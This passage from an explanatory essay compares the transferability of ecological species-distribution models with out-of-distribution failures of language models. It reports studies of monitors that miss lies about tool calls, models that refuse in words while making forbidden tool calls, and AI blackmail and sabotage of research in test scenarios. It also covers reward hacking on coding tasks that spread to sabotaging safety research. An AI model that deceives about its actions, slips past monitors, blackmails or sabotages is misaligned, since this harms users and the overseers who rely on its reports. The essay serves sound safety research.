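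ExDet can still miss a combination of three features, because it uses only the correlations between pairs. Suppose the third feature is a language other than English. A quarter of the training examples have none of the three features, and each possible pair of features accounts for another quarter. No two features are then correlated. Every training example has a squared distance of 3, and so does a harmful request in Swahili to a model with tools. The ratio is 1, so ExDet classifies the request as familiar. More features make this problem worse, since 20 yes-or-no features have about a million combinations and most safety data sets would lack nearly all of them.

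### Harmful requests with tools

Several experiments in 2026 tested the combination of harmful requests and tools. Outsiders usually can't check whether a model's safety data included this combination, but most published safety training and testing concerns text. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave mock tools to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. All six sometimes refused a request in words while making the forbidden tool call. This still happened 219 times when the instructions told the model to check that an action was authorized before taking it.

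*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared matched versions of 384 harmful requests, with and without tools, on five open models. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the tool version. The model with the lowest rate rarely used tools for harmful requests, but every call it made for them was unsafe. The tool versions also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

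Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, controlled part of the training. They trained seven small open models on 80 plain-text refusals of harmful requests and 80 ordinary answers, with no tool calls in either. They then gave the models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 new harmful requests. In three models, harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and the models still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. The results for the other four were unclear because one also used the tool less for harmless requests, two stopped using it for those requests, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls.

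This is a pilot with one training run per model. All seven models got the same training examples and faced the same new combination, so any score based on named features would be the same for all of them and couldn't explain why their outcomes differed. The difference must come from something else, such as what each model had learned before.

### Range checks in thousands of dimensions

Range checks such as MESS work poorly on embeddings. Suppose there are n training points and one variable, and a new point comes from the same distribution. The new value is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, and it falls outside the training range only if it is the lowest or the highest. The chance that it falls inside is therefore (n − 1)/(n + 1). With d independent variables, the chance that it falls inside every range is

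((n − 1)/(n + 1))^d

With 1,000 training points and 20 independent variables, a new point from the same distribution has a probability of about 0.96 of falling within the training range on every variable. With 4,096 variables, a common length for a language model's embedding, the probability is about 0.0003. MESS would therefore label nearly every new text as strict extrapolation, even though the texts come from the training distribution.

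Real embedding dimensions are correlated, which makes the problem less extreme. More data also helps, and a million training points bring the probability back above 0.99. But then the check is too lenient, because a text can be inside all 4,096 ranges and still combine values in a way that no training text does.

### Whether learning in high dimensions is always extrapolation

A stricter test is whether a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training data, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it. It cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if there are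 more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the intuition that in high dimensions, most of a shape's volume is close to its surface.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They took an image network with embeddings of 512 numbers, kept a random 10, 20 or 30 of them, and counted how many test photos fell inside the hull of a million training photos. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. They conclude that models in use are always extrapolating, and that being outside the hull does little to predict whether a model will be right, since networks often classify photos outside it well.

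One reply, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) attributes to the deep-learning researcher François Chollet, is that they measured in the wrong space. Natural data may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and a network may interpolate along that surface. Similarly, the midpoint of a winding road between two villages isn't on the straight line between them. The paper concludes that both accounts are probably right.

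*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) tested this reply on small image classifiers. A second network compressed each classifier's 128-number embedding, and four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the accuracy. Most test images lay inside the hull in this compressed space. But compression can make points appear to be inside a hull when they aren't. For example, no corner of a high-dimensional cube lies inside the hull of the others, yet many appeared to when Balestriero and colleagues used eight methods to map the corners to two dimensions. The preserved accuracy is some evidence that Bonnasse-Gahot's result isn't just an artifact of compression.

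When images were compressed to 16 numbers, about half the test images fell outside the hull, and distance to the nearest training image predicted the classifier's mistakes better than hull membership did. An image inside the hull but far from any training image was at risk of being misclassified, while one just outside was usually classified correctly. The two sides disagree about what to call extrapolation, but both found that hull membership predicts errors poorly. Mobility-oriented parity and the dissimilarity index, the ecological measures that use distance to nearby points, therefore look like better candidates for embeddings than MESS.

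### Monitors that use distance

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether distance helps to catch misbehavior by language models. They started with a guard model, a language model trained to estimate whether a conversation is unsafe. Existing guard models have seen vast amounts of safety data, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations without certain failures, then tested it on seven sets of those failures.

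They combined the guard model with two novelty detectors. One computes the Mahalanobis distance between a new conversation's embedding and those of safe training conversations. The other uses perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations. The table gives the share of conversations that each monitor flagged with a 9-billion-parameter model.

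| Monitor | Jailbreaks | Scheming | False claims about tool calls | Hidden tool calls | Average of all seven failure sets | Harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 46.3% | 37.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 61.1% | 45.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 64.7% | 47.7% | 2.7% | 8.5% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With both | 70.0% | 51.4% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

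Feng and colleagues' reported averages are higher, at 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both detectors, because they include a set of familiar failures that every version catches about 91% of the time. The gain is still substantial. In another family of models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with a novelty detector matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter one without a detector.

All the monitors nearly always missed deception about tools. Perplexity fails there because it is averaged over the whole conversation, so a lie of a few words about one failed call barely changes it. Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness because it was computed from the guard model's own embeddings, which Feng and colleagues note can merge cases whose differences didn't matter in training. Weighting the dissimilarity index by importance carries the same risk.

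The Swahili column shows that unfamiliar conversations aren't necessarily unsafe. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the distance detector flagged almost all of them. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to its reference data cut the share flagged to 7.6% without reducing average recall. This fix is easy once someone has noticed the problem. However, none of the seven failure sets covered misbehavior in Swahili, which the added examples would presumably also make look more familiar.

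### Closeness to safe examples

One could also use distance in the other direction and treat a response as safe if it resembles safe ones. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines a simple version of this, which other researchers had proposed for detecting models with hidden triggers. The method averages the embeddings of known safe responses and scores a new response by its cosine similarity to that average, which depends on the angle between them.

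Safe examples alone don't show where the unsafe ones are. Suppose safe responses average 0.8 along the axis that points toward the safe average. The score then ranks safe responses higher on average than unsafe ones if the unsafe ones average 0.6, but lower if they average 0.9. The safe examples are the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell which case holds by collecting more of them.

Kadadekar measured how often this matters, using four embedding models and three collections of labeled responses. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random safe response above a random unsafe one, so 0.5 is chance. In the two collections with human labels, safe and unsafe responses answered the same prompts, and scoring responses by similarity to the safe average gave an AUC of 0.457 to 0.545. In the third, which a jury of language models had labeled, the same score gave 0.358 to 0.405,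 so unsafe responses usually scored higher than safe ones. Scoring responses along the line from the unsafe average to the safe average gave 0.588 to 0.738 on the human-labeled collections and 0.754 to 0.793 on the third.

Maxent avoids a similar problem by comparing presence records with background points. Kadadekar tried the equivalent, an unlabeled mixture of responses, which worked fairly well when many of the responses were unsafe, but the AUC fell close to chance when only 5% were. Using between 80 and 634 labeled unsafe responses recovered most of the performance. These results apply to similarity to a single average, not to the Mahalanobis detector, which also uses the spread of the safe examples and isn't meant to show that familiar conversations are safe.

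### When the embeddings change

An embedding's axes can change whenever a developer updates the model, whereas a degree Celsius means the same thing in every region. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from their embeddings, then perturbed the embeddings to imitate an update, without retraining the classifier. With a perturbation of 0.028 on their scale, the classifier's AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50. Its confidence was above 0.8 on 72% of its mistakes, so monitoring confidence wouldn't have revealed the failure.

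Sahoo and colleagues describe a disturbance of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree, but this seems too low for their random-noise version. The formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of an embedding's 896 or more coordinates, which would move the embedding by about 0.6 times its length and turn it by about 30 degrees. They also caution that real updates may change embeddings differently. Their experiment is a good reason to recheck a classifier or distance threshold after every update, but it doesn't measure how much damage a typical update does.

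### Can a sequence of tokens be in-distribution?

A more basic objection is that nobody can say what "in-distribution" means for a sequence of tokens. Temperatures have an order, so 15 °C is between 10 and 20 °C, but nothing is between "refund" and "password". One could object to using perplexity as the definition because it only restates that the text is unfamiliar to the model.

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) formally defines the training support as the set of token sequences the model saw in pretraining. It then examines how badly models that fit those sequences perfectly could do on any sequence within a distance δ of the support. The definition is coherent, but almost every long prompt is a sequence that nobody has written before, so the result depends on how one measures distance.

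As the objection says, there is no single answer. Ecologists don't have one either and must first choose a reference set, as with northern Kenya. Feng and colleagues made their question similarly specific by asking whether a particular failure, such as lying about a tool call, appeared in the monitor's safety training. They used a language model to check that it was almost entirely absent. The failure surely appears somewhere in the pretraining text, but they argue that models learn which behavior is acceptable mostly from later training.

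Experiments can then test whether such a definition is useful. The guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it had trained on and 31.3% of those of the kinds excluded from training, although some of the excluded kinds may be harder to spot. In a similar test, adding perplexity raised the share of excluded failures that the monitor caught to 36.3%, which it need not have done if perplexity only restated unfamiliarity.

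## How accuracy changes when niche models are moved

A novelty score shows how far new conditions lie from the training data, but not how much accuracy a model loses there. To measure the loss, ecologists have to test the model in a place or period for which they also have records, as they have done for many birds, trees, fish and insects. Models usually lose accuracy when they are moved, but the loss varies a lot, and geographic distance explains only part of it.

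### Twenty published transfers

Yates and colleagues collected 20 published transfers over distances from tens to thousands of kilometers. The original researchers considered nine of them successful, including those for the Eurasian badger, the northern pike and garlic mustard. Five failed, including those for the koala, the common toad and the Asian tiger mosquito. The other six had mixed results, which depended on the algorithm for two birds, on the location for the blue whale, and on the species in the remaining three cases.

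Yates and colleagues conclude that a niche model's success after a move depends most on how much the new environment differs from the original, and little on the distance in kilometers or years. Some short transfers failed and some long ones worked. A valley and the ridge above it can have very different climates, while two distant coasts can have nearly the same one. Some models have also predicted more reliably over centuries than over shorter or longer periods.

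Yates and colleagues chose the cases for variety, and each research team defined success differently, so nine out of 20 isn't a success rate. Measuring the typical loss of accuracy requires a common scale.

### How much accuracy invasive species models lose

Invasions are a good test because records from a species' native range are geographically independent of those from places it has invaded. In *Species distribution models have limited spatial transferability for invasive species*, Liu, Wolter and colleagues (2020) combined 65 studies covering 235 species. They rescaled every accuracy measure to run from 0 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible). An AUC of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance of ranking an occupied site above an unoccupied one, becomes 8. They classified anything below 5 as worse than random.

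Models trained in the native range had an average accuracy score of 9.39 there and 6.64 in the introduced range. This is equivalent to a drop from 0.88 to 0.33 on the true skill statistic, which runs from −1 to 1. Models of birds and mammals scored highest in the introduced range, at 7.33. Models of aquatic species scored lowest, falling from 7.89 to 4.79, perhaps because people record fewer of these species.

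Part of this drop probably comes from inflated scores in the home region. Cross-validation tests a model on records from the same region as its training records, and Liu and colleagues warn that such data aren't really independent. Models that were more accurate at home still tended to transfer better, but when Liu and colleagues looked at plants, aquatic species, and warm- and cold-blooded land animals separately, only plants showed this clearly.

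Models with more presence records and fewer predictor variables also transferred better. Liu, Wolter and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Biological invasions reveal how niche change affects the transferability of species distribution*, that the number of records mattered more than whether the species' niche had changed.

### Trees, past climates and birds

Roberts and Hamann (2012) tested models of 24 western North American tree species in new regions and in the past, using about 55,000 present-day sample plots and 931 fossil records from 6,000 to 21,000 years ago. The median AUC was 0.90 in cross-validation, 0.78 in regions left out of training, and 0.75 in the past. Accuracy was therefore only slightly lower thousands of years ago than in a new region today. Scores in cross-validation and in the independent tests were highly correlated, so cross-validation was still useful for choosing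 between models even though it overstated their accuracy.

Charney, Record and colleagues (2021), in *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space*, examined 108 tree species from the same part of the continent. They conclude that niche models may be limited in predicting ranges beyond the environmental data used to fit them. Fitzpatrick, Lorenz and colleagues (2018), in *How will climate novelty influence ecological forecasts?*, used North American fossil pollen to assess how reliable forecasts will be in novel climates. No past period exactly matches the climates expected this century, so tests against fossils can show how models perform in novel climates generally, but not how they will perform in those particular climates.

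The North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which observers count birds along fixed routes, allows a test with many more transfers per species. Ecologists divided the ranges of 129 species into hexagons of about 106,000 square kilometers. They trained a random forest on each hexagon that had at least 30 routes and used it to predict the species' abundance in the others. They scored the models by the correlation between predicted and observed abundance. For the 109 species whose models did at least modestly well in the hexagons they were trained on, the correlation was 43% lower on average in other hexagons.

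The table compares these tests by the share of above-chance skill lost in each move. Chance is 5 on Liu and colleagues' scale, an AUC of 0.5 for the trees, and a correlation of 0 for the birds.

| Species | Move | Score at home | Score after the move | Skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 invasive species | Native to introduced range | 9.39 out of 10 | 6.64 out of 10 | 63% |
| 24 trees | To other regions | AUC 0.90 | AUC 0.78 | 30% |
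| 24 trees | To the past | AUC 0.90 | AUC 0.75 | 38% |
| 109 birds | To other parts of the range | Varies by species | Varies by species | 43% |

The rows differ in species, variables and methods, so their ranking doesn't mean much. But the models lost a substantial part of their skill in every move, including the bird models, which were moved only within the species' own range.

### Geographic and environmental distance

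For 96 bird species, the ecologists also checked which single factor best predicted how well a model moved between two hexagons. The factors were the geographic distance between the hexagons, whether one was closer to the edge of the species' range than the other, and how much the two overlapped on each of eight climate and vegetation variables. Overlap on at least one of the eight variables was among the best predictors for 54% of species, and geographic distance was among the best for 28%. No factor clearly improved the prediction for 23%.

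This seems to support Yates and colleagues, but the comparison included eight environmental variables and only one measure of geographic distance. Distance was a top explanation for more species than any single environmental variable. The best of those, the amount of vegetation, was a top explanation for 22% of species. Geographic distance may stand in for things that the eight variables leave out, such as different competitors or local populations with different tolerances.

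Liu and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between 229 models that researchers had transferred only to conditions found in both ranges and 212 models without that restriction. This result is harder to reconcile with the environmental explanation. The comparison used a yes-or-no measure taken from each original study, so it could miss a gradual effect. Even so, it suggests that staying within familiar conditions isn't enough to make a transfer work. Nguyen and Leung (2022) say ecologists don't agree on whether niche models are transferable, and note that they build these models in widely different ways.

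I think environmental dissimilarity is a better guide than distance to how accurate a moved model will be, but only if the modeler measures the right variables, which differ between species.

### The forecast horizon

Suppose a modeler accepts that accuracy will fall and wants to know how far is too far. Yates and colleagues suggest using the forecast horizon, the point beyond which predictions are no longer good enough to be useful. It can be a distance in space, time or environmental conditions. To find it, the modeler:

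1. chooses a measure of prediction quality, such as the true skill statistic (TSS);
2. chooses the lowest acceptable value;
3. tests the model at increasing levels of novelty, and finds the level at which quality falls below that value.

In an invented example, a model's TSS is 0.70 at sites with a dissimilarity index near 0.1, 0.58 near 0.3, 0.44 near 0.5 and 0.31 near 0.7. A team deciding where to look for a rare plant might accept a TSS of 0.4, since a wasted trip does little harm. Linear interpolation between the test results puts that team's horizon at a dissimilarity of about 0.56. A team deciding where to release an endangered animal might want a TSS of 0.6, which puts its horizon at about 0.27, so it can use the same model in far fewer places.

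The horizon marks where the model is still good enough for a particular purpose, whereas the area of applicability can include places where the expected error is too high for the model to be useful. But finding the horizon requires test data from unfamiliar places, which modelers often lack.

Some ecologists have proposed a general limit of predicting no further beyond a variable's sampled range than a tenth of that range. In the invented region from earlier, the hot, dry site is exactly at this limit, and the hot, wet site is well within it because the rule ignores novel combinations of variables.

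Yates and colleagues say that the minimum similarity a transfer needs is still unknown. One reason is that ecologists don't agree on how to measure how well a model transfers, so they can't pool their results into one curve. Another is that the same amount of novelty matters more for some species than for others. Models of butterflies with long flight seasons transferred less accurately, and the bird models did worse for short-lived species and those with large ranges. The effect also depends on which variable is novel, because a species limited by rainfall may barely respond to a new temperature. And researchers rarely test explicitly how models perform in novel conditions, so there are few curves to compare.

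### When transfer works in only one direction

A model may transfer well from region A to region B but poorly from B to A, even though the distance is the same. Suppose temperatures run from 5 to 25 °C in region A and from 12 to 20 °C in region B. Training data from A cover B's whole temperature range, but training data from B leave out A's coldest and hottest places. For a model trained in B, a site at 5 °C gets a MESS score of 100 × (5 − 12) / (20 − 12) = −87.5. A symmetric measure of similarity would miss this difference. The measure in the bird analysis was the temperature range that two regions share divided by their combined range, which here gives 8/20, or 40%, in both directions.

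Liu and colleagues found that niche models scored about the same on average whether researchers moved them from the native range to the introduced one or the reverse. This suggests that native ranges aren't reliably better training data than introduced ones, though the comparison rests on 441 models in the first direction and only 72 in the second. Because the result averages over many species, accuracy could still depend heavily on direction for individual pairs of regions, with the differences canceling out.

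A clearer case of asymmetry comes from machine learning. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) trained driving agents on either the WOMD dataset or the less diverse NuPlan dataset, then tested them on the other without further training. Agents trained on NuPlan succeeded less often and left the road more often on WOMD than agents trained on WOMD. Agents trained on WOMD left the road less often on NuPlan than agents trained on NuPlan, and some also succeeded significantly more often.

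Without a comparison to an agent trained on dataset B, an agent trained on dataset A could seem to transfer badly to B just because B is harder to predict. The results fit the idea that training on diverse data improves transfer, but two datasets can't confirm it because they differ in more than diversity.

### Judges of agent safety

Language models that judge the safety of AI agents show a related pattern. Such a judge reads the record of an agent's task, including the user's request and the agent's tool calls, and labels it safe or unsafe. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DRAFT*, trained judges on one dataset and tested them on others, using three datasets:

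- ASSEBench has 2,293 records across 29 kinds of application, including many borderline cases.
- R-Judge has 569 shorter records, with a similar mix of risks.
- AuraGen is fully synthetic. Its software generates harmless plans and inserts risks into them, so that a judge can learn to stop an agent before it acts.

Judges trained on ASSEBench did well on R-Judge. Judges trained on AuraGen with ordinary fine-tuning gave nearly every ASSEBench record the same label. In a separate test on AuraGen, one small fine-tuned judge caught none of the unsafe records, so its TSS was 0, but its accuracy was still 59%.

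Ordinary judges trained on ASSEBench also got much worse on AuraGen, so this isn't a clean case of one-way transfer. ASSEBench and R-Judge are better described as close to each other and far from AuraGen. Wang and colleagues attribute the good transfer to this closeness and consider it almost a test on familiar data. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of a model's internal features, and such plots can distort distances.

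The collapse depended on the learning method as well as the dataset. Wang and colleagues' own design first compresses the record into a short internal summary, then judges the record and summary together. It still worked on ASSEBench after being trained on AuraGen.

### Apparent distance and relevant distance

*ATBench* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on about 2,000 program-generated records and raised its accuracy on R-Judge by 6.6 percentage points. This synthetic data was close enough to the test in some relevant way to help, so AuraGen does not show that synthetic training data is always too remote from real use. How remote the data was is unclear because descriptions of R-Judge conflict. *ATBench* calls it a collection of real agent records, whereas Wang and colleagues say that language models wrote the records and people labeled them.

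In the Nawal pilot, too, plain-text refusals clearly reduced harmful tool calls in three of the seven models, although all seven were trained on the same examples.

The distance that matters for accuracy depends on how the model represents its inputs. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Foundations Embeddings for Wildfire Susceptibility Mapping* (2026) shows this for maps of fire risk. The researchers trained models on fires in the Australian state of Victoria. Some models used physical variables such as rainfall and wind, and others used embeddings that a Google system had computed from satellite images, climate records and other data. The researchers then applied both kinds of model to the same two places, Canberra and an area west of Sydney. The AUC of the physical-variable models fell by about 25% on average, while that of the embedding models rose by about 4% in Canberra and fell by about 2% near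 Sydney.

The embeddings cover 2017 to 2025, the same years as the fires, so they may partly record burned ground, and this may explain their success. A model that recognized burn scars would transfer well without having learned what makes land likely to burn.

A developer shouldn't choose or reject safety training data based only on how similar it looks to deployment. Saying that a dataset transferred well because it was "close in what matters" can become an empty explanation if people decide what mattered after seeing which transfers worked. A developer could instead choose the relevant features in advance, rank several training sets by their distance from the deployment context on those features, and check whether the nearer ones transfer better. The judge experiments didn't do this, and three datasets would be too few for a convincing test.

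## What a model does where it has no training data

A model still makes predictions outside its training conditions, but the training data can't determine what those predictions should be. The choice of algorithm largely determines what a niche model predicts there, and one hypothesis is that the pretraining text determines what a language model predicts.

### Truncation, clamping and free extrapolation

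*An evaluation of transferability of ecological niche models* (Qiao, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways a niche model can behave outside the range of its training data. Truncation treats all conditions outside that range as unsuitable. Clamping keeps the prediction at the value it had at the edge of the range. Free extrapolation continues the fitted curve.

Take the invented sloth curve from earlier, exp(−(T − 26)²/18), and suppose that all the training data lies between 20 and 28 °C. The three methods then give these suitability scores:

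| Temperature | Truncation | Clamping | Free extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 0 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 31 °C | 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 35 °C | 0 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Clamping works badly at the hot end because the data stops near the curve's peak. The model gives 35 °C a score of 0.80 and would give 60 °C the same. Qiao and colleagues warn that clamping near a peak makes predictions too broad. Free extrapolation looks sensible here only because we assumed the bell shape is right. If a modeler had fitted a rising straight line to records between 20 and 24 °C, the model would score 35 °C higher than any temperature in the data.

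Maxent users can choose between these methods. *Global Potential Distribution of Bactrocera carambolae and the Risks for Fruit Production*, which maps where a fruit fly could live worldwide, switched extrapolation off because the model had no information about how the fly responds to new climates. *Would Climate Change Influence the Potential Distribution and Ecological Niche*, a study of the bluetongue virus and the insect that spreads it in Peru, plotted its records against temperature and rainfall before choosing a method.

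The choice can affect most of a forecast. *Climate-Change Projections of Habitat Suitability and Spatial Patterns* uses three climate models to forecast where bamboos that giant pandas eat could grow in part of China in the 2070s. Under high emissions, two of the species gain 89 and 388 square kilometers of habitat. But 66% and 97% of those gains, respectively, are in places where at least one of the climate models predicts conditions outside the training range, though none are in places where all three do.

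### Sixteen virtual species

With a real species, it's hard to tell whether a model has extrapolated badly or the species has never reached a suitable place. Qiao and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 16 species for the simulations mentioned earlier, in which error rose with novelty. They condensed 19 climate variables for mainland Eurasia into three axes, which kept 82.6% of the variation, and defined each species' fundamental niche as a sphere in this space. The spheres had eight centers and two sizes. A species could live anywhere the climate fell inside its sphere, and nowhere else.

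For each species, the researchers divided Eurasia into six regions, each with an equal share of the places where the species could live. In their first experiment, they trained 11 algorithms on one region at a time and tested them on the other five. The presence records were a random 10% of the suitable map cells in the training region. They converted the scores to a yes-or-no map by counting a cell as suitable if it scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring training record.

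The test cells fell into three grades of increasing novelty: overlapping, novel combinations, and strict extrapolation. Overlapping cells had climates inside a surface fitted tightly around the training climates.

Every algorithm did well on overlapping cells and got worse as novelty increased. For six of them, the true skill statistic (TSS) dropped quickly at novel combinations and approached 0 under strict extrapolation. The other five stayed better than chance.

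| Algorithm | Behavior beyond the training records | What fell as novelty rose | TSS under strict extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOCLIM, convex hull, minimum-volume ellipsoid | Truncation at or near the edge | Sensitivity, sharply | Near 0 |
| Kernel density estimation, Marble | Truncation, with gaps inside the range too | Sensitivity, sharply | Near 0 |
| GARP | Extrapolation along an uneven curve | Sensitivity, sharply | Near 0 |
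| Boosted regression trees | Clamping | Sensitivity and specificity | Above 0 |
| Maxent | Extrapolation, then clamping farther out | Sensitivity and specificity | Above 0 |
| Generalized additive model | Extrapolation along a nearly straight decline | Sensitivity and specificity | Above 0 |
| Generalized linear model | Extrapolation along a simple curve | Sensitivity | Above 0 |
| Ecological niche factor analysis | Slight extrapolation | Sensitivity | Above 0 |

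The first five algorithms in the table missed suitable places because they truncate, and a model that classifies every new climate as unsuitable has a TSS of 0. Under strict extrapolation, Maxent generally found the largest share of the suitable places, but it also had the lowest specificity, so it classified many unsuitable places as suitable.

The comparison between algorithms isn't quite even. Maxent, GARP, boosted regression trees and the two regression methods also need background or absence points, which the researchers drew from all of Eurasia. This gave those five algorithms some information about the other regions' climates, which may have helped them there. The researchers also used default or common settings, so careful tuning might change the ranking.

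No algorithm recovered the existing fundamental niche accurately from one region. Maxent, boosted regression trees, the additive model and niche factor analysis overestimated the niche's size on average, while the five truncating algorithms underestimated it. The generalized linear model came closest in both volume and overlap. Qiao and colleagues warn against concluding that the model transfers well in general, because one region's records usually don't contain enough information to recover the niche.

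An algorithm's tendency to predict too much or too little can also change with the species. In *Ecological niche modeling re‐examined*, a study of Darwin's fox, the generalized linear model and Maxent extrapolated most often and boosted regression trees least often. With the virtual species, however, boosted regression trees made broad predictions. Clamping could produce both results, because it leads to broad predictions when the predicted value at the edge of the data is high and narrow ones when it is low. The threshold also matters, and changing it affected Maxent's results for the fox more than any other algorithm's.

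### From one region to five

In the second experiment, Qiao and colleagues trained the algorithms on every possible set of one to five regions, 62 sets in all. This time they took the background points only from the training regions, and they tested each model on all of Eurasia.

Average TSS rose for every algorithm as the number of training regions grew, mainly because the models missed fewer suitable places. Specificity changed less, and was above 0.9 even with one region for all algorithms except Maxent, GARP and niche factor analysis. Some of the rise in TSS comes from the design, since the test area included the training regions and so contained little that was new to a model trained on five of them.

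The ranking of the algorithms also changed as regions were added. Maxent and niche factor analysis were relatively good with one region, but they soon stopped improving, and with five regions they were among the worst. BIOCLIM and the minimum-volume ellipsoid, which both truncate, were then among the best, along with boosted regression trees and the two regression methods. Qiao and colleagues therefore recommend an algorithm that predicts broadly when the records cover little of the niche, and one that stays close to the data when they cover most of it. Ecologists rarely know how much of the niche their records cover, and they may need outside evidence, such as physiological experiments or expert opinion, to find out.

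### Why the same records fit infinitely many niches

Suppose a region's temperatures run from 20 to 24 °C and a species lives throughout it. The species' true niche could be exactly 20 to 24 °C or any wider range that contains it, such as 10 to 30 °C. All of these ranges fit the records perfectly, and more records from the same region would not rule any of them out.

Suppose the region also has places at 15 to 20 °C, and the species is absent from all of them although it could easily have reached them. The lower limit must then be about 20 °C, but the upper limit could still be anything from 24 °C up. Qiao and colleagues make the same point about their virtual species. Records from one region often lay near one edge of the niche. Several algorithms seem to have detected that edge, which may explain why they predicted better than chance in new climates, but no algorithm could find the opposite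 limit.

An assumption about shape can make up for missing data. If a modeler knew that a niche was a sphere in three dimensions, they could calculate the whole niche, including the side nobody had sampled, from four points on its surface that don't all lie in one plane. But they would be inferring the unsampled side from the assumed shape, and a modeler who wrongly assumed a sphere would get an equally precise but false answer.

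AI safety researchers face the same ambiguity with goals. Two goals can produce the same behavior throughout training and different behavior elsewhere, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. For example, an assistant that has learned "don't help users do harm" and one that has learned "refuse messages that sound harmful" may give identical replies in every training conversation. But they could behave differently if they read a harmful instruction in a politely worded email while working as agents on another task. The training conversations fit both rules, so something else must determine how a model responds to that email.

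### The pretraining-prior hypothesis

In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues proposed that a model tends to fall back on its pretraining prior where its safety training has gaps. In the blackmail test, the model would treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it the way such stories about AIs usually go.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gives a theory of how this could work. To predict text well, a model has to learn to simulate the characters in it, including real people and fictional robots. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, without changing its basic nature. The theory would explain why training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also made it sabotage safety research. On this account, the training changed what kind of character the Assistant was, and that character would behave badly elsewhere too. When the researchers explicitly asked for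 cheating during training, the broader misbehavior disappeared. Anthropic is confident that the theory explains an important part of how assistants behave today, but not that it is complete or that it will still hold as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

Kutasov and colleagues compared their hypothesis, that the prior fills a gap in training, with two others. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the bad behavior, or training for other skills might have taught it. They give several kinds of evidence for their own hypothesis.

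The first is an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when that AI was called Claude. We would expect this if safety training had shaped the character called Claude more than AI characters in general. However, the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also doesn't show where the bad behavior came from, though the researchers' best guess is that it came from science fiction.

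They then tried to change the prior directly. They took a model that had only been through pretraining, trained it on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, and gave it some generic chat training. It misbehaved significantly less in the honeypot tests than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test situations. Another set of about 12,000 stories portrayed good mental health, for example by narrating how a character sets boundaries or stays calm in a hard conversation. Adding these to the other documents cut misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

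Training on a large collection of constitution documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it. But these models and the finished Claude Opus 4.5 still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so the link between the model and the character was incomplete.

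Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement learning would erase the effect. They started with four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic chat and agent training, and the other three had first trained on constitution documents. The advantage from the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and the models kept improving.

The version without documents improved too, which Kutasov and colleagues take as evidence that reinforcement learning had not caused the problem. This is reasonable evidence against accidental rewards in safety training as the cause, but it is weaker evidence about training for other skills, because the run used only environments meant to teach harmlessness.

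The document experiments support the hypothesis, but good stories might reduce blackmail whatever its cause. Kutasov and colleagues also found that better safety demonstrations helped, as did adding tool definitions to safety prompts. Both results fit a gap in training, but they don't show that the pretraining prior fills it.

### OpenAI's test of good and bad documents

Two months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a much weaker effect. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant.

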